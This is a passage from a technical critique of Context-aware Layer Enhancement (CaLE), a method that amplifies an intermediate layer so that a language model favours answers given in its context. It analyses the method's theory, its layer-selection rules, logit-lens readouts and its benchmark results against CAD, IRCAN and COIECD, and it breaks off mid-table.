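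These results suggest that the intermediate layers contain a useful signal about reliability. But half of each score is the frequency of the answer, and the comparison with SConU-Pro doesn't show how much of the gain comes from reading many layers instead of only the last. The score also measures the effect of the whole question, so it can't show whether an answer came from a supplied passage or from memory.

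### Whether a falling curve means lost information

The infimum in V-entropy selects the best reader in a family. Yuan and colleagues use only the logit lens, so their family effectively has one member and the infimum changes nothing. A larger family that included the lens could lower the surprise but not raise it, so the plotted value is a lower bound on what such a family could extract. This bound can fall from one layer to the next even if the amount the family could extract stays the same or rises.

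This can happen when the output matrix decodes an intermediate layer badly even though a slightly different matrix could decode it well, which is the format mismatch noted earlier. The mismatch can distort any comparison that involves an intermediate layer, but not the reading of the last layer, because the logit lens at that layer is the model's own output.

Another possibility is that the later layers change only the model's confidence. Suppose that at layer 26 the answer has a probability of 0.70 and six other words have 0.05 each. If the later layers only halve every logit, the answer's probability falls to 0.38. The measured information drops by about 0.6 nats, slightly more than in the earlier example. But no information has been lost, because the ranking of the words is the same and doubling the logits would bring the answer's probability back to 0.70.

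The choice of data makes confidence the more important explanation for the curves. According to their appendix, Yuan and colleagues used only prompts that the model answered correctly and took its predicted token as the answer, so the answer always had the highest logit at the last layer. Multiplying the logits by a large enough number would push the answer's probability as close to 1 as desired, and the surprise toward 0. If the family included readers that rescale the logits this way, the conditional V-entropy of the last layer would be exactly 0, and no earlier layer could contain more usable information. On these prompts, a fall at the end of the curve can only mean that the model's final confidence in the answer is lower than its confidence under the logit lens at an earlier layer.

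Models do have parts that adjust confidence in this way. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that write mostly in directions that have almost no effect on the output matrix's result. These neurons have little direct effect on any word's score, but they change the size of the hidden state. The final normalisation then rescales the rest of that state, which changes the model's confidence without changing the predicted token. *Darkness Visible* (2026), a layer-by-layer analysis of a 12-layer model, shows confidence falling slightly at the end of the model. After "Abraham", the top prediction is "Lincoln" from the first layer on, and the last feed-forward layer slightly lowers its probability.

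The sample includes only correct answers, so it also leaves out the failures that CaLE is meant to fix, such as a prompt on which the model favours "Google" at layer 26 and then outputs "Apple". Including such prompts might well make the late fall steeper, because the current sample keeps only cases where the answer did well at the end. So the curves don't count against the idea that correct answers lead at earlier layers and then lose that lead. Ma and colleagues' counts of reference answers that ranked first and then dropped are more direct evidence for it, though they have the weaknesses already described.

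### Better features before the last layer

Yuan and colleagues support their interpretation with evidence that intermediate layers are often more informative than the last one. The workshop paper they cite, *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), tested three small models on embedding tasks, in which a vector represents a whole text. Using the best intermediate layer instead of the last raised average accuracy by at least 2%. *Layer by Layer* (2025), a larger study from the same group (Skean, Arefin and colleagues), covered 32 such tasks and several kinds of model, including Pythia, Llama 3 and BERT. Some intermediate layer beat the last one on nearly every task, with average gains of 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often around the middle of the network.

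The tasks were to classify texts, group similar ones and rank search results. None required the model to produce a next word. Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer does worse because it can become too specialised in its training objective. For a generative model, that objective is predicting the next word, which is also how it answers a question about a passage. The specialisation that makes the last layer worse for grouping texts could therefore make it better for answering questions. The embedding results show that the last layer isn't best for everything, but they give little reason to expect it to be worse at naming the company that makes a phone.

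Closer evidence comes from prompts whose worked examples have wrong labels. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) found that stopping at an intermediate layer gave more accurate classifications than running the whole model, including in Llama 2 7B. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports the same pattern for three models on which the logit lens works poorly. With wrong examples, accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last. Lower confidence in right answers can't explain these drops, because the outputs themselves were wrong.

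However, these experiments point in the opposite direction from the CaLE account. The early layers favoured the true label, and the late layers apparently gave the misleading context more influence. The wrong examples are part of the context, so a model that follows them is relying on its context more. The last layers can therefore make a prediction worse without weakening the influence of the context.

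### What a trained reader would settle

The tuned lens learns a matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$ for each layer, trained so that the prediction read from that layer matches the model's final output. The logit lens ignores what later layers add, but if they add roughly the same vector to every hidden state, $b_l$ can supply it. The matrix corrects for gradual changes in how layers represent the same information. Training the matrices and vectors for all layers takes less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

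The corrections can be large. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, an older open model, the logit lens's average distribution differed from the model's final one by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the average outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models compared in the tuned-lens paper differ by 0.0068 bits. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the logit lens's top prediction was often the word the model had last read. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) found that, on two-option questions, the top word in the middle layers was often an ordinary word instead of one of the two answer letters, so only the upper layers were informative.

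Using a trained lens also changes how much accuracy appears to improve across layers. In the 12-layer model studied in *Darkness Visible*, the logit lens ranked the right next word first 10.8% of the time after the seventh layer, while the tuned lens, which is trained, did so 19.0% of the time. Both reached 39.0% after the last layer, so the last five layers added 28 percentage points when measured with the logit lens and 20 with the tuned lens. Accuracy did not fall at any layer with either lens, but the test used ordinary text, not questions about a passage.

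The logit lens works better on some models than on others. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, trained classifiers to predict whether a model's answer to a trivia question was correct, using readings from every layer. On Llama 3 8B, the classifier was 78.2% accurate with logit-lens readings and 77.9% with tuned-lens readings, and the differences were equally small on two Llama 2 models. Most of the models in the CaLE experiments are Llama models, so the lens may work tolerably well on them. But a classifier can learn to compensate for a consistent bias in its inputs, while a curve of average probabilities retains all of that bias.

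Repeating CaLE's measurement with the tuned lens would show how much of the late fall comes from the readout method. If the peak at layer 26 disappeared, it probably came from a consistent difference in format or confidence, which the tuned lens learns to remove. If the peak survived on particular prompts, the later layers had changed the predictions on those prompts in a way the lens could not predict. However, a disappearing peak would not prove that layer 26 lacked the answer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports an objection that the tuned lens tends to skip to the final answer when a prompt requires unstated intermediate steps. Because the lens has learned to predict final answers, it might show "Apple" too early if that is the final answer.

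A newer method, the Jacobian lens, avoids training on the final output. It estimates how a small change in the hidden state would affect the output, averages this over many prompts, and uses the result in place of all the later layers. The logit lens is the special case in which that estimate leaves the hidden state unchanged. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the Jacobian lens is most informative at intermediate depths, roughly 38% to 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. In later layers, its readings approach the model's output. The lens could help show what layer 26 contains, but it is less suited to measuring what information is lost after that layer.

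To measure usable information, researchers would have to train a reader for each layer on the correct answers and test it on new questions, including ones the model gets wrong. The passages should contain falsified answers, so that a reader could not succeed by picking up the model's memory. Even then, comparing separate readers can mislead, because a deeper layer may lose some information and gain other information, and the difference in scores shows only the net change. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) cites work by Hewitt and colleagues, who measured what deeper layers add to the initial word vectors and found more than separate comparisons had suggested.

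The same conditional measure could test directly whether the last layer $L$ has lost something that layer 26 contained:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(h_{26} \to Y \mid h_L) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid h_L) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid h_L, h_{26})$$

A clearly positive value would mean that layer 26 holds information about the context's answer that the same family of readers can't extract from the last layer. A value near zero would mean that the last layer still holds that information and the model outputs "Apple" anyway. The second result is quite possible, since *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that the top final-layer logits preserved details of the input that didn't affect whether the model answered yes or no. In that case, amplifying layer 26 might still correct the answer, but by giving "Google" more weight against "Apple" rather than by restoring lost information.

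## Amplifying one layer: how Context-aware Layer Enhancement works

Context-aware Layer Enhancement (CaLE) strengthens the hidden state of one layer while a model computes its answer. It needs no training and leaves the model's weights alone. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the method with Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. Their prompt states "Apple A5 is developed by Google" and ends with "Apple A5 was created by". The logit lens puts "Google" first at layer 26, but the model answers "Apple". After CaLE strengthens layer 26, the model answers "Google". (The question itself contains the word "Apple", so the model may have copied its wrong answer from there instead of recalling who makes the chip.)

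### Choosing a layer and strengthening it

For each combination of model and dataset, Yuan and colleagues select one layer, the context-aware layer, and strengthen it for every question. They have two ways of selecting it.

The supervised rule uses 500 questions with known answers from the training data. The researchers strengthen one candidate layer, measure the model's accuracy $A$ on the 500 questions, and repeat this for every layer except the last. They then keep the layer with the highest accuracy:

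$$l^* = \arg\max_{l} A(l, D_{\text{val}})$$

For a 32-layer model, this takes up to 15,500 answers. The known answers must come from the passages, so for NQ-Swap they are the substituted answers. Anyone tuning CaLE for conflicts in their own documents would probably have to write questions with known answers first.

The unsupervised rule needs no known answers. The model reads each question $q$ once with its passage $c$ and once without, and the researchers compare the hidden states at every layer using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another:

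$$\text{KL}_c(l) = \text{KL}\big[P(h_l \mid q, c)\,\Vert\,P(h_l \mid q)\big]$$

They average this over all the questions and select the layer with the largest average. This rule also takes much less compute, because two runs per question cover all the layers.

Having selected layer $l$, they strengthen it in one of two ways. CaLE-A multiplies its hidden state by an amplification factor $\alpha$:

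$$h'_l = \alpha\, h_l$$

CaLE-R instead adds a copy of $h_l$ to the hidden state after each of the next $n$ layers:

$$h'_k = h_k + h_l \qquad \text{for } l+1 \le k \le l+n$$

The copies accumulate in the residual stream. After the next layer, the stream contains $h_l$ twice, once because it was already there and once because of the copy:

$$h'_{l+1} = 2h_l + a_{l+1} + m_{l+1}$$

The layer after that adds its own output, and CaLE-R adds another copy, which makes $3h_l$. After $n$ layers the stream is

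$$h'_{l+n} = (n+1)\,h_l + \text{the outputs of layers } l+1 \text{ to } l+n$$

The derivation in Yuan and colleagues' appendix shows that each copy in CaLE-R is added on top of the previous ones. They describe $h_k$ in the formula as the "original" state of layer $k$, but this cannot mean the state from an unmodified run, because then the copies would not accumulate and $h_l$ would have a weight of 2 for any $n$.

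For CounterFact, Yuan and colleagues set CaLE-A's factor to 5 and have CaLE-R add copies to three layers. For the other datasets, they use a factor of 3 and one layer. The selected layer therefore has a weight of 5 in CaLE-A and 4 in CaLE-R on CounterFact, and weights of 3 and 2 on the other datasets. Because CaLE-A's intervention is stronger in both cases, any difference in results between the two methods could partly reflect that strength.

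### What the later layers receive

Normalisation removes a hidden state's overall size, so multiplying the state by 5 barely changes what the next component reads. *DyLLM* (2026) proves this for RMSNorm: the root mean square of $\alpha x$ is $\alpha$ times that of $x$, so dividing $\alpha x$ by it cancels the factor. In practice the cancellation is very slightly inexact because implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. Because of this property, the model in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) can repeatedly shrink its residual stream to stop it from growing too large, with little effect on what the next component receives.

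Under CaLE-A, then, attention in layer $l+1$ receives the same input as before and produces the same output $a_{l+1}$. The factor survives in the residual stream, which is now $\alpha h_l + a_{l+1}$. The feed-forward layer reads a normalised version of this sum:

$$\text{Norm}(\alpha h_l + a_{l+1}) = \text{Norm}\!\left(h_l + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,a_{l+1}\right)$$

With a factor of 5, whatever attention has just written counts for a fifth as much, relative to $h_l$, as it normally would. Yuan and colleagues note this compression in their appendix. Their equations also imply something stronger, which they don't state. Divide the whole stream after layer $l$ by $\alpha$ and call the result $g_k = h'_k/\alpha$. Then

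$$g_l = h_l, \qquad g_k = g_{k-1} + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,(a'_k + m'_k)$$

where $a'_k$ and $m'_k$ are the outputs of layer $k$ in the amplified run. Every later component normalises the stream before reading it, and so does the output matrix, so none of them can distinguish $g_k$ from $h'_k$. Multiplying layer $l$ by 5 is therefore equivalent to leaving it alone and dividing everything the later layers write by 5.

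So CaLE-A weakens the output of the layers after the selected one rather than adding information to the selected layer. In a 32-layer model, selecting layer 25 with a factor of 5 makes the last seven layers write at a fifth of their usual strength. Selecting layer 15 with a factor of 3 makes the last seventeen write at a third. This reduces everything those layers write, including support for the answer in the passage.

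CaLE-R has nearly the same effect as CaLE-A. With one copy, layer $l+1$ runs normally before the copy is added, so the result differs from CaLE-A with a factor of 2 only in that layer's feed-forward output and in how later layers respond. With three copies, the weight on $h_l$ builds up from 2 to 4 over three layers. Yuan and colleagues call CaLE-R equivalent to a particular value of $\alpha$ in their main text, but acknowledge in the appendix that later layers respond differently to the two methods.

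Yuan and colleagues leave two details of CaLE unclear. They call it a one-time intervention but don't specify whether they repeat it for each token of a longer answer. They also don't specify whether they strengthen the hidden state at every position in the prompt or only at the last one. If they strengthen every position, the later layers also add less to the hidden states of the passage, and attention heads that attend to the passage use states closer to those of layer $l$. The two versions could therefore give different answers.

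### Answers that amplification corrects and answers it spoils

Suppose that the logits at the selected layer are 3 for "Google" and 1 for "Apple", and that the later layers add 4 to "Apple" and nothing to "Google". Suppose also that the later layers add the same amounts after amplification, which isn't true of a real model but keeps the arithmetic simple. If we ignore the final normalisation for now, the final logits are

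$$\text{Google: } 3\alpha \qquad\qquad \text{Apple: } \alpha + 4$$

Without amplification, "Apple" has the higher logit, 5 to 3. With a factor of 2, both logits are 6. With any larger factor, "Google" has the higher logit, for example 9 to 7 when the factor is 3.

Amplification can also override a correct revision made by later layers. Suppose the roles are reversed, so that the selected layer favours "Apple" by 3 to 1 and the later layers add 4 to "Google". This might happen if the passage reads "Apple doesn't make this phone; Google does" and the model only accounts for the negation in the later layers. The unmodified model correctly answers "Google", by 5 to 3. Multiplying the selected layer's scores by 3 makes "Apple" win by 9 to 7.

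We can state the general condition by letting $d$ be the lead of the passage's answer over its rival at the selected layer, and $e$ the amount that later layers add to this lead. Both can be negative. The unmodified model gives the passage's answer if $d + e > 0$, and the amplified model gives it if $\alpha d + e > 0$. Amplification changes the outcome in only two kinds of case:

- It corrects the answer if the passage's answer leads at the selected layer and the later layers outweigh that lead by a moderate amount, with $-\alpha d < e < -d$.
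- It spoils the answer if the passage's answer trails at the selected layer and the later layers just make up the deficit, with $|d| < e < \alpha|d|$.

With a factor of 5, a lead of 2 becomes 10, so the passage's answer stays ahead as long as the opposing contribution is below 10. But if the passage's answer trails both at the selected layer and at the end, no factor above 1 can put it ahead.

Amplification favours whichever answer leads at the selected layer, regardless of where that answer came from, so CaLE makes a model more faithful only if the leading answer is usually the one in the passage. The supervised rule in effect searches for the layer at which corrected answers most outnumber spoiled ones. Its performance does not depend on whether V-usable information explains why a layer is a good choice.

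### Proposition 3.1 and very large factors

Yuan and colleagues support CaLE with a theoretical result, Proposition 3.1. It concerns the V-entropy of the last layer, which here is the model's average surprise at the right answer. Let $v_j$ be the logit of token $j$ at the selected layer. If the right token $k$ has the highest of these logits, the proposition states that

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} H_{\mathcal{V}_f}(\alpha) \approx 0$$

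For a single question, if $u_j$ is what the later layers add to the logit of token $j$, the surprise is

$$\ln\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne k} e^{\,\alpha (v_j - v_k) + u_j - u_k}\Big)$$

Each $v_j - v_k$ is negative, so as $\alpha$ grows, every term in the sum shrinks towards 0, and so does the surprise. This works only if the later contributions don't grow as fast as $\alpha$. Yuan and colleagues justify that step in a footnote by saying that $\alpha$ approaches zero, which looks like a slip, since the limit takes $\alpha$ to infinity. The step still holds, because the later components receive only normalised inputs, which are limited in size, so their outputs are limited too, however large $\alpha$ is.

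The right token must lead on every question in the dataset, because V-entropy is an average over questions. Suppose "Google" is right but trails "Apple" by 1 at the selected layer. By the same formula, the surprise grows by about 1 nat each time $\alpha$ increases by 1. A single question like this would make the average grow without limit as $\alpha$ increases. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the right token will lead, so they use a fixed, moderate factor.

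Yuan and colleagues also leave the final normalisation out of the proof "for analytical simplicity". Researchers often simplify in this way, as we did when we treated the normalisation as a fixed scale in the earlier example of "Google" and "Apple" after layer 26. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) keeps it in the equation as a scale $s$ shared by every component's contribution to the logits. But $s$ depends on the size of the whole stream, so it shrinks as $\alpha$ grows. A fixed scale is reasonable for describing one run of a model, but not for a proof about what happens when the stream becomes infinitely large.

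Restoring the normalisation gives a different limit. The derivation is not in Yuan and colleagues' paper, but it takes only one line. Let $r_\alpha$ be the sum of everything the later layers write when the factor is $\alpha$. Then

$$\text{Norm}(\alpha h_l + r_\alpha)\,W_U = \text{Norm}\!\left(h_l + \tfrac{r_\alpha}{\alpha}\right) W_U \;\longrightarrow\; \text{Norm}(h_l)\,W_U = \text{LogitLens}(h_l)$$

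Since $r_\alpha$ is bounded, $r_\alpha/\alpha$ goes to zero as $\alpha$ grows. The model's output therefore approaches the selected layer's own logit-lens prediction, as if the model had stopped at that layer (early exit). The V-entropy approaches that of the selected layer, which is 0 only if the layer already gave every right answer a probability of 1. For example, if the logit lens gives "Google" a probability of 0.70 at layer 26, the surprise tends to 0.36 nats.

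The table shows how much this matters in the stylised case, where "Google" and "Apple" are the only two words. For the last column, suppose that $h_l$ and the later additions are vectors of equal length at right angles to each other, and that the logits of 3, 1 and 4 already include the unmodified model's normalisation. Amplification then multiplies all the logits by an extra factor of $\sqrt{2/(\alpha^2+1)}$.

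| Factor | Google's lead before rescaling | Probability of "Google", normalisation held fixed | Probability of "Google", normalisation restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 88% | 71% |
| 5 | 6 | 99.8% | 84% |
| 10 | 16 | almost 100% | 90% |
| Limit | infinite | 100% | 94% |

The answer changes at a factor of 2 in both columns, because rescaling all the logits together doesn't affect which is highest. With rescaling, though, the model's confidence in "Google" levels off at 94%, the probability the selected layer gives it on its own.

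The proposition thus gives no reason to expect CaLE to do better than early exit. Any advantage has to come from moderate factors, which let the later layers contribute without dominating. These layers do seem to contribute, since the measured information in the amplified Llama models kept rising after the selected layer, whereas in a pure early exit it would stay level. The derivation also fits the results for Llama 2 7B on CounterFact. Yuan and colleagues describe the scores for different factors at layers 20 to 25 as converging around 70%, which is close to the 70.8% for early exit.

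### The argument for the unsupervised rule

The unsupervised rule is meant to find the layer with the most usable information about the answer $Y$ without knowing $Y$. Yuan and colleagues derive it from a bound:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(h_l; Y) \;\le\; I_{\mathcal V}(h_l; q) + I_{\mathcal V}(h_l; c \mid q) \;=\; \mathbb{E}[\text{KL}_q(l)] + \mathbb{E}[\text{KL}_c(l)]$$

$\text{KL}_q$ compares the hidden state for the question alone with the hidden state for an empty input. The reasoning is that the passage and question together determine the answer, so a hidden state can't contain more information about the answer than about the passage and question combined. The information about the passage and question splits into one part for each, and each part equals an average KL divergence.

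Every step is correct for mutual information, but none of them has to hold for usable information. The inequality fails in the earlier example with squares. Let $T$ be the number that is −1, 0 or 1, so that $Y = T^2$ and $T$ determines $Y$ just as a passage and question determine an answer. Let the hidden state be $Y$. With the same bell-curve predictors, the hidden state has usable information about $Y$ (0.22 nats if the curve has a variance of ½) but, as before, none about $T$. It therefore has more usable information about the answer than about what determines it. Similarly, a language model's hidden state that makes "Google" easy to predict may be of little use for reconstructing a whole passage.

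The split into two parts has no general basis either. Hewitt and colleagues define conditional V-information by conditioning on an extra input to the predictor. Yuan and colleagues instead divide up what the observer is trying to predict, and that definition provides no rule for doing so.

The final step, from information to KL divergence, reverses the direction of prediction. $\text{KL}_c$ describes how much the passage reveals about the hidden state, but the quantity of interest is how much the hidden state reveals about the passage. The two are equal for mutual information, but Xu and colleagues showed that they can differ for usable information.

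Even if an upper bound is valid, the layer with the largest bound isn't necessarily the best one. If the bounds for two layers are 5 and 4 but the true amounts of information are 1 and 3, choosing the larger bound selects the wrong layer. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their bound offers no guarantee. They found that in CounterFact, $\text{KL}_c$ rose and fell with the measured information about the answer but $\text{KL}_q$ did not, so they dropped $\text{KL}_q$. The remaining expression isn't an upper bound on anything in particular, so the rule relies on the observed correlation.

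### How to get a distribution from one hidden state

A KL divergence compares two probability distributions, but a model that reads one prompt produces one vector at each position and layer. In the identity for mutual information, $P(h_l \mid q)$ is the distribution of hidden states that the same question would produce with different passages. Suppose four equally likely passages each name a different company. If they produce four different hidden states, the divergence is $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats. It has this value at every layer where the four states differ, even slightly, so it would help little in selecting a layer.

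Yuan and colleagues instead obtain $P(h_l \mid q)$ by deleting the passage from the prompt, which yields another vector. They don't explain how they turn either vector into a distribution, and the ACL Anthology entry for their paper includes a PDF but no code that would show how.

The most natural guess is that they apply the logit lens to each hidden state and compare the resulting probabilities over the vocabulary, since they use the lens for their other measurements. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.7 at some layer with the passage and 0.1 without it. If we treat all other words as a single alternative, the divergence is

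$$0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.1} + 0.3 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.9} = 1.03 \text{ nats}$$

If the model has already learned the fact and assigns the answer a probability of 0.6 without the passage, the divergence is only 0.02 nats. Similarly, in Llama 2 7B, the divergence was higher for unknown facts than for known ones, by 0.05 at layer 15, 1.30 at layer 25, and 0.15 at layer 32. Both rules also select layer 25 for this model on CounterFact.

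On this reading, $\text{KL}_c$ has an advantage over the information curves because it subtracts what the model would have predicted without the passage. However, it measures any change the passage causes, helpful or not. Moving probability from "Apple" to "Samsung" would raise it as much as moving the same probability to "Google", and a passage that only changed the expected answer format would also raise it.

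Another way to get a distribution is to apply a softmax directly to the entries of each hidden state. But hidden states tend to grow with depth, as *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) points out, so the differences between entries would probably grow too and bias the selection towards late layers. Someone reimplementing the rule could follow the published description faithfully and still select a different layer.

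### How often the two rules agree

The evidence for the correlation consists mainly of curves for six models on CounterFact. Yuan and colleagues describe it as strong but don't report a coefficient. Even a high coefficient wouldn't prove much, since two quantities that are both low in the early layers and high in the late ones will correlate even if they peak in different places. If the researchers computed both quantities from the logit lens, some of the agreement would also come from the shared method.

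A more useful test is whether the unsupervised rule selects the best-performing layer. For each model, the table lists the layer selected by the supervised rule, then the one selected by the unsupervised rule. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, Llama 3.2 3B has 28, and the others have 32.

| Model | CounterFact | NQ | NQ-Swap | SQuAD | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25 / 25 | 26 / 26 | 15 / 26 | 22 / 26 | 22 / 21 |
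| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 / 26 | 28 / 25 | 19 / 23 | 26 / 26 | 30 / 25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23 / 23 | – | – | – | – |
| Mistral 7B | – | 25 / 25 | 15 / 25 | 25 / 27 | 22 / 30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | – | 32 / 39 | 29 / 25 | 36 / 38 | 35 / 36 |

The rules agree in two of the three cases on CounterFact, the dataset Yuan and colleagues used to establish the correlation, but in only three of the other sixteen cases.

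Small disagreements may not mean much, because with 500 questions and an accuracy of around 75%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points. The supervised rule therefore can't reliably separate neighbouring layers that work about equally well, though testing every layer on the same questions helps. To check how stable the choice of layer is, Yuan and colleagues drew validation sets of several sizes, 20 times each, and counted how often the rule picked the most common layer. They concluded that 500 questions are enough, but they ran this check only on Llama models and CounterFact.

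On NQ-Swap, the two rules choose layers that are far apart, by 11 layers for Llama 2 7B and 10 for Mistral 7B. With CaLE-A, the supervised choice scored 5 to 11 points higher in all four models. One possible explanation is that by layer 25 the hidden state already contains both the memorised answer and the one from the passage, so amplifying it strengthens both. Amplifying layer 15 would weaken what later layers contribute, including much of what the model recalls from memory. If so, the layer where the passage changes the prediction most is a poor place to intervene when the passage contradicts memory, which is the situation CaLE is meant to help with.

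## What the amplification experiments found

Yuan and colleagues tested CaLE on five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B answered CounterFact questions. Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B answered questions from NQ, NQ-Swap, SQuAD and StrategyQA. The researchers don't report the number of test questions, but the scores differ by multiples of about 0.05 points, which suggests around 2,000 questions per score. If so, each score has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, and gaps of a point or less between methods could easily be due to chance.

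### Four other ways to make a model use its context

The simplest comparison method is early exit, in which Yuan and colleagues stopped the model at whichever layer gave the best results. CaLE approaches early exit as its amplification factor grows, so it has to score higher than early exit to show that the later layers still contribute something useful.

Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *IRCAN*, strengthen individual neurons in the feed-forward layers. To find the right ones, they record each neuron's activation for the question alone, $v_q$, and for the question with its passage, $v_{cq}$. They then leave the passage in the prompt, move the neuron's activation from $v_q$ to $v_{cq}$ in 20 small steps, and add up the effects on the probability $P$ of the correct answer:

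$$\text{Attr} = (v_{cq} - v_q)\int_0^1 P'\big(v_q + t\,(v_{cq}-v_q)\big)\,dt = P(v_{cq}) - P(v_q)$$

The second equality, which is not in their paper, follows from basic calculus when only one neuron changes at a time. For example, if the probability of "Google" drops from 0.60 to 0.55 when one neuron is reset to the activation it has without the passage, that neuron scores 0.05. IRCAN selects the neurons that most often rank among the top 20 for a question and multiplies their weights by a fixed number. It needs correct answers to find these neurons, just as CaLE's supervised rule needs them to find a layer.

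In its developers' tests, IRCAN raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B on MemoTrap from 24.5% to 56.1%. MemoTrap's prompts call for an unfamiliar ending to a familiar proverb, such as "returned" instead of "forgotten" after "Long absent, soon".

Context-aware decoding (CAD) leaves the network alone and changes only its output. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model with and without the passage at every step. If $z_c$ are the logits with the passage and $z_0$ the logits without it, the new probabilities are

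$$\text{softmax}\big[(1+\lambda)\,z_c - \lambda\, z_0\big]$$

Suppose the logits with the passage are 3 for "Google" and 4 for "Apple", and without it they are 0 and 5. The passage raises the logit for "Google" considerably, but the model still answers "Apple". With $\lambda = 0.5$, the new scores are 4.5 for "Google" and 3.5 for "Apple", so the model answers "Google". CAD can be used without knowing the correct answers, but it roughly doubles the computation. Its developers set $\lambda$ to 1 for knowledge conflicts, and on NQ-Swap it raised the EM of the original 30-billion-parameter LLaMA from 9.6% to 37.7%. Yuan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5.

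The subtraction can do harm when passage and memory agree, because it then penalises the right answer for being one the model already knew. COIECD, an earlier method that Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024) present in *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*, tries to avoid this. For each candidate word, it compares the word's surprise given the passage with the model's average surprise without the passage. If the difference lies within a certain band, COIECD treats the word as free of conflict. With $p_c$ and $p_0$ as the word's probabilities with and without the passage, and $g = \log p_c - \log p_0$, the word's score is

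$$\begin{cases}\log p_0 + \lambda g & \text{inside the band}\\ \log p_c + \lambda g & \text{outside it}\end{cases}$$

The 2024 experiments set $\lambda$ to 1. The upper line then reduces to $\log p_c$, the model's ordinary prediction, and the lower one becomes CAD with $\lambda = 1$, so COIECD applies CAD to only some words. On NQ, where many passages agree with memory, Google's FLAN-T5 3B had an EM of 46.0%, which CAD lowered to 38.9% and COIECD raised to 48.8%.

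Yuan and colleagues also include a cruder relative of CAD, contrastive decoding (CD), which ranks sufficiently probable words by $g$ alone.

### Results on CounterFact

The table gives EM on CounterFact, with layers chosen by the supervised rule and no change to the decoding.

| Method | Llama 2 7B, all | Llama 2 7B, unknown | Llama 2 7B, known | Llama 3.1 8B, all | Llama 3.2 3B, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
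| Unmodified | 54.32 | 42.53 | 90.90 | 57.72 | 57.67 |
| Early exit | 70.76 | 66.47 | 86.86 | 67.52 | 71.91 |
| IRCAN | 71.15 | 63.56 | 89.35 | 65.57 | 76.61 |
| CaLE-R | 74.86 | 69.22 | 92.25 | 71.06 | 76.81 |
| CaLE-A | 74.98 | 69.62 | 91.30 | 73.91 | 79.21 |

CaLE-A had the highest overall score in all three models. Nearly all of its gain in Llama 2 7B came from unknown facts, where EM rose by 27 points. On known facts, EM rose by 0.4 points, well within the margin of error.

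These are large improvements, but they don't show that CaLE overrides a model's memory. The passages are true, yet the unmodified Llama 2 7B got almost half of the questions wrong with the right answer in the sentence just before. Some of those errors may come from firm false memories and others from wording. The prompts are unfinished sentences, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", and a model could reasonably continue with "the French language", which might not count as an exact match for "French". Yuan and colleagues report only EM for CounterFact and don't analyse the errors, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain comes from naming the answer sooner.

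Early exit alone achieved 80% of CaLE-A's gain in Llama 2 7B, 61% in Llama 3.1 8B and 66% in Llama 3.2 3B, so most of the benefit on this dataset seems to come from keeping the late layers from changing the answer. But those layers can also help. Llama 2 7B's score on known facts fell by 4 points with early exit but did not fall with CaLE-A, which weakens the late layers without removing them.

Using labels to choose the layer made little difference here. The rules with and without labels chose different layers only in Llama 3.1 8B, where CaLE-A scored 73.9% with labels and 72.7% without them.

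### Adding a decoding method

CaLE changes a hidden state and CAD changes the output, so a developer can use both at once. Yuan and colleagues call the two kinds of method complementary. The table compares the CounterFact score for CaLE and CAD combined with the score the model would reach if their separate gains added up.

| Model | Unmodified | CAD | CaLE-A | Both | If the gains added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
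| Llama 2 7B | 54.32 | 63.67 | 74.98 | 75.66 | 84.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.72 | 66.92 | 73.91 | 77.71 | 83.11 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.67 | 69.77 | 79.21 | 82.06 | 91.31 |

CAD added 9 to 12 points to the scores of the unmodified models but only 1 to 4 points to those of the amplified ones, so the methods evidently correct many of the same answers. For Llama 2 7B, the 0.7 points that CAD added to CaLE-A could be due to chance. CaLE-R alone scored slightly lower than CaLE-A on that model, and adding CAD raised its score from 74.86% to 76.81%, the highest of any combination.

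CaLE also seems to limit the damage that CAD does on known facts. In Llama 2 7B, CAD alone reduced EM on these facts from 90.9% to 79.5%, and COIECD, which is meant to prevent such losses, still reduced it to 81.1%. With CaLE-A and CAD together, EM was 88.7%, possibly because amplification gives the right answer a bigger lead, so the subtraction is less likely to reverse it. Adding CAD to early exit and IRCAN lowered their overall scores in this model by 0.8 and 1.8 points, respectively.

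### Results on NQ-Swap

NQ-Swap is the only one of the five datasets that tests what a model does when the passage contains a false answer. The table gives exact match (EM) scores. The columns "with labels" and "without labels" refer to the supervised and unsupervised rules, respectively, for choosing CaLE-A's layer.

| Model | Unmodified | IRCAN | CaLE-A with labels | CaLE-A without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
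| Llama 2 7B | 53.73 | 58.32 | 63.83 | 58.78 |
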